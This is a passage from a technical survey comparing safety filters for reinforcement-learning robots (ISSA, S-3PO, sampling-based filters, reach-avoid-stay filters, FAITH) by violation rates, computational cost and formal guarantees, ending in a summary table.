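Fewer corrections make training faster. At the search time measured for Point, 27 corrections per 100 steps add about ten minutes to a training round of 30,000 steps, while S-3PO's lower rate adds about one minute. This time saving matters less if the safeguard stays on after deployment, because the controller must still allow time for a search at any step.

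S-3PO also offers an alternative to penalizing large corrections, the usual remedy for action aliasing. In a test with four hazards, its imaginary cost, which is based on the change in the safety index, led to fewer violations than a cost based on the size of the correction. The change in the index is probably the better signal because a small correction can prevent a serious collision, while a large one can make little difference to safety.

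### Where ISSA itself let violations through

The S-3PO experiments also show that ISSA can fail while it is active. At the end of training, the episode cost on Ant was 0.35 with TRPO-ISSA and 0.36 with TRPO alone. On Walker, it was 0.21 with TRPO-ISSA and 0.24 with TRPO alone. Averaged over all of training, ISSA roughly halved the cost on both robots, well short of the zero violations reported for the four-legged Doggo.

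The likely explanations are that a legged robot cannot produce the braking and turning that the design rule assumes, or that the search misses safe actions that exist. *Sim2CBF* (2026) warns of the second problem because methods that sample actions and pick the closest safe one scale poorly with the number of controls.

With ISSA, the Point robot also had violations when there were eight pillars, but its episode cost was only 0.07, compared with 3.16 for TRPO alone. Crowded scenes break the assumption that only one obstacle is critical at a time. ISSA still removed nearly all of the cost for this wheeled robot, so it degrades more gradually here than on legged robots.

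### Learning how actions change the index

ISSA needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state. Ma and colleagues trained a car to cross an intersection in SUMO, a traffic simulator, and had to leave PPO-ISSA out of the comparison because SUMO cannot reset vehicles this way. Their safe set actor-critic needs no resets because it learns from ordinary driving.

A neural network takes a state and an action, and predicts

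φ(next) − max{φ(x) − η, 0}.

The action is safe if this difference is zero or less. Each step provides one training example, because the robot can measure its distance and approach speed before and after. A second network assigns each state a weight for unsafe actions, and the policy learns to maximize reward minus the violation multiplied by this weight. After training, the robot needs only the policy and does no search.

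In Safety Gym, violations occurred only early in training, but at the intersection a cost rate of about 0.5% remained. Ma and colleagues attribute this to other vehicles driving into the car after it had stopped. They also ran the trained policy on an in-vehicle computer connected to the simulator. The policy met the safety condition even when they added random errors to the measured positions and speeds of other vehicles, with standard deviations of up to 0.2 m and 0.2 m/s.

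The method takes its index parameters from ISSA's design rule, so it has the same limitations. *Joint Synthesis of Safety Certificate and Safe Control Policy* (2021) removes this dependence by learning the parameters along with the policy. During training, an outer loop adjusts them to make increases in the index less frequent. The paper proves that the policy and parameters converge to local optima, but this does not guarantee safety before training ends.

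### Checking a whole plan and keeping a way to stop

ISSA looks one step ahead and relies on the index to account for everything after that. Park, Sung and Ahn (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee*, simulate many steps ahead instead. Their filter can then use a plain distance test, with no speed term and no design rule. At each time step it does the following:

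1. Predict the state that the reference action would lead to.
2. From that state, sample N sequences of future actions and simulate each for H steps.
3. If any sequence avoids all obstacles, carry out the reference action and store the safest sequence as a fallback.
4. Otherwise, carry out the first action of the fallback stored earlier and keep the rest for the next step.

For a mobile robot, every fallback ends at a standstill, so the robot can extend it indefinitely by staying still. Park and colleagues prove that if the filter accepts the first reference action, the robot stays safe at every later step. The proof assumes accurate predictions and a horizon longer than the robot's stopping time. The example robot needs half a second, or 25 steps of 0.02 s, to stop.

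The stored plan gives the filter an advantage over ISSA. If the sampling misses every safe sequence, the filter intervenes unnecessarily but still has a safe action to carry out, whereas ISSA has no action prepared if its search takes too long.

More samples therefore make the filter less intrusive without making it any safer. Park and colleagues require

N ≥ (2/ε)·(ln(1/β) + 1).

With this many samples, if the filter intervenes, we can say with confidence 1 − β that at most a fraction ε of the sequences it could have drawn were safe. For ε = 0.1 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, N is 757, which is more than necessary. If over 10% of the sequences were safe, the chance of missing them all in 350 independent draws would be below 10⁻¹⁶.

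The distribution the samples come from matters more than the number of samples. The filter uses a distribution that can cover several routes around an obstacle at once. On a grid of robot positions, it intervened at 4,672 points, while a version that concentrated on one route intervened at 5,730. Drawing ten times as many samples reduced the filter's interventions only to 4,549. In a separate run, the one-route version got stuck and never reached the goal.

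The main test was an intersection without traffic lights, with 100 cases each for three, four and five vehicles. Without the filter, a learned controller caused collisions in 4, 12 and 15 cases. With the filter there were no collisions, but it intervened in 8, 21 and 38 cases. With five vehicles, at least 23 of the 38 cases with interventions would have ended without a collision anyway. The filter also controlled the acceleration of every vehicle, so the test does not show how well it would work around pedestrians or human drivers.

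With N = 757 and H = 20, the filter must simulate 15,140 steps at each time step, plus those needed to choose the sampling distribution. By comparison, ISSA's first phase takes at most 110 queries for a robot with two controls under the settings used earlier. At MuJoCo's speed for Point, 15,140 steps would take more than ten seconds on one processor. The filter is better suited to vehicles with simple equations of motion, because a computer can run thousands of those simulations in parallel.

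ISSA can also make a small correction in cases where this filter switches to a fallback action, which may be far from the reference action. *Sim2CBF* describes a compromise from earlier work, in which the controller blends the reference and fallback actions, giving the fallback more weight as the robot nears the edge of the safe region. Park and colleagues offer no guarantee for a robot that starts in an unsafe state, while ISSA's second theorem covers its return to safety.

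### Learning the worst that can follow from an action

A neural network can learn the outcome of long simulations in advance. The idea is to learn a function Q(x, u), the highest value that φ₀ will ever reach if the robot takes action u now and then acts as safely as possible. With x′ = f(x, u), the exact function satisfies

Q(x, u) = max{φ₀(x), min Q(x′, u′)},

where the minimum is over the next action u′. An action is acceptable if Q is zero or less.

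The two cars from the first section show how this accounts for speed without a hand-designed index. Both are 50 m from the forbidden zone. The car at 20 m/s has a Q of about −17 if it brakes now, because it stops 17 m short of the zone. If it holds its speed for one more second before braking, Q is about +3. For the car at 30 m/s, Q is +25 even if it brakes immediately.

Once the network has learned Q, the safeguard can check an action without a simulator. But the network learns from recorded steps, which must include failures or near-failures for it to identify what leads to them. Its values are also approximate, so an action with Q below zero may still be unsafe.

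*Winning a Won Game* (Nguyen et al., 2026) extends the idea to robots that must finish a task as well as avoid harm. Its reach-avoid-stay filter learns one value for remaining safely in a target area and another for reaching a state from which that is possible. During training, an opposing network generates disturbances that make the task as hard as the network can.

In simulation, a four-legged robot with a reach-avoid-stay filter had to jump across a 25 cm gap while an opponent pushed it with up to 30 newtons. It crossed, landed and stayed safe in 86.9% of 1,000 episodes. With a filter that only avoided failure, the robot stayed safe in 85.6% of episodes but completed the task in 0.7%, mostly because it did not get across. In simulated car races, the two filters had similar rates of collision-free races (98.0% and 98.2%), but the reach-avoid-stay filter averaged 9.63 overtakes per race,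 compared with 1.00 for the other filter.

Like the simpler filter, ISSA's index contains no information about the goal, so progress depends entirely on the policy. This is reasonable when stopping is safe and the robot can try another route, but it is poorly suited to a jump, where a robot that stops halfway falls into the gap. On the other hand, Oh and colleagues prove their guarantees for exact values and note that these guarantees do not automatically extend to learned values.

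### Searching for an action or training a network to choose it

Even with a learned Q, the safeguard has to find an acceptable action close to the reference action. Zhao and colleagues point out that AdamBA works with other energy functions, so it could do this search too, testing whether Q(x, u) ≤ 0 instead of checking the next value of φ.

*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) uses a simpler search. Its safeguard for a robot arm receives camera images and a written instruction such as "avoid the wine bottle", which a vision-language model converts into a list of numbers. When the reference action fails the test, the safeguard samples up to 200 candidates and picks the acceptable one closest to the reference action. Some candidates are random variations on the reference action, and in some tasks others come from a policy trained only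 for safety.

With the search, each step takes about 220 ms, but the arm needs a new action every 50 ms. Carrying out the safety policy's action directly takes 43 ms, nearly all of it for processing the images. The search adds about 0.9 ms per candidate, roughly as long as a MuJoCo query for Point. Replacing a simulator with a network does not by itself make the search fast, though evaluating all the candidates in one batch might.

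In a task where the arm carries a block past other objects, the filter reduced collisions from 76% to 46% of 50 scenes, but task success fell from 100% to 40%. Using the safety policy directly gave 44% collisions and 46% success, so the search had no benefit there. It did help when the arm had to stack three blocks, raising the success rate from 33% to 52%. Tabbara and colleagues name the camera view as the main source of the filter's failures, because it has no depth information and an arm touching an object can look the same as one passing in front of it. The camera view cannot be the only cause, though, since a version given exact object positions had the same 46% collision rate.

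Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, train a network to output the corrected action in one pass. Training minimizes

‖u − uʳ‖² + λ·max{Q(x, u) + δ, 0},

where δ is a safety margin and λ a weight that grows during training. The first term keeps the correction small, and the second penalizes unacceptable actions. If no action is acceptable, the second term still favors the least harmful one. ISSA's projection problem has no solution in that case.

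Zhang and colleagues kept the trained policy and Q but replaced the network with a search over 1,025 sampled actions. On a simulated car task from Safety Gym, this lowered the share of safe runs from 100% to 96.9% and the average return from 19.2 to 18.8. The search was also 18 times slower than the network. On a simpler task with one control, both versions were safe in every run.

This experiment may show a risk of searching with a learned function, though it doesn't test ISSA, which searched with an exact simulator. The closest acceptable action lies near the edge of the acceptable set, where a small error in Q can make an unsafe action pass. The policy had also trained with the network, so it may have been poorly adapted to the search's corrections.

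FAITH's strongest results are for a humanoid robot with 29 controlled joints, far too many for ISSA's grid search. The robot had to walk without letting any part of its body enter a protected area. It succeeded in 99.95% of 4,096 simulated runs and kept 97% of the return it earned without a filter. With a push at the start of each run, 85.5% of runs were safe, compared with 21.5% without a filter. After a hard push, the robot gave up its balance and fell away from the protected area.

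However, a hand-designed rule did nearly as well as FAITH. It treated the humanoid as a point whose velocity the controller could set directly, and applied a barrier function to the walking command. When walking, it was as safe as FAITH, at 99.95%, and kept 90% of the return. Under pushes, its most cautious setting was safe in 84.5% of runs, and the difference from FAITH could be due to chance.

ISSA might work on robots with many joints if it searched over the speed and turning commands sent to a walking controller, which would reduce the search to two or three controls. The design rule would still need reliable limits on how fast the robot can brake and turn while walking.

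### When an explicit rule is worth having

An explicit index is easy to change. To keep the robot 20 cm away instead of 15, the designer changes d_min. If the brakes are weaker, the designer uses the design rule to calculate a new k. A learned Q has the old requirements built into its weights, so it generally needs retraining. Tabbara and colleagues report that training one of their filters takes three to five days on a single GPU.

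Their written instructions are meant to avoid this retraining, but so far they transfer only partly. In a test that steered the arm toward the object it had been told to avoid, collisions rose from 26% to 52% when the objects were unfamiliar. For ISSA, the kind of object doesn't matter as long as the robot knows the object's size, position and speed.

A designer can also find the weak points of an explicit rule by calculation. A few lines of algebra show that the index fails when the robot is parked and a person approaches from the side. Finding a similar gap in a neural network requires testing the right situation. FAITH acknowledges that learning errors leave its controller without a formal guarantee.

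The choice often depends on whether collisions during training are acceptable. They do no damage if the robot can train entirely in simulation, and a learned filter is then attractive for robots with complex bodies. If a physical robot has to learn while it operates, ISSA and the sampling-based filter can protect it from the start, provided the simulator is accurate.

| Situation | Method | Main requirements | What the proofs cover | Work per step |
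|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two controls, few fixed obstacles, no collisions allowed in training | ISSA | Simulator at run time, speed and braking limits | Staying safe and returning to safety | Usually up to 110 queries |
| Simulator available only for training | S-3PO | As for ISSA, but only in training | Safety without the safeguard, if the policy never needs correcting | One policy evaluation |
| No resettable simulator, early collisions acceptable | Safe set actor-critic | Design rule and training data | Convergence to a locally optimal policy | One policy evaluation |
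| Cluttered scene, robot can stop and wait safely | Sampling-based filter | Very fast simulator at run time | Staying safe after a safe first step | 15,000 or more simulated steps |
| Many joints, collisions in training harmless | FAITH | Training data that include failures | No guarantee for the trained networks | Two network evaluations |
| Stopping midway is dangerous | Reach-avoid-stay filter | Training data and a defined target | No guarantee for the trained networks | Network evaluations for each candidate |
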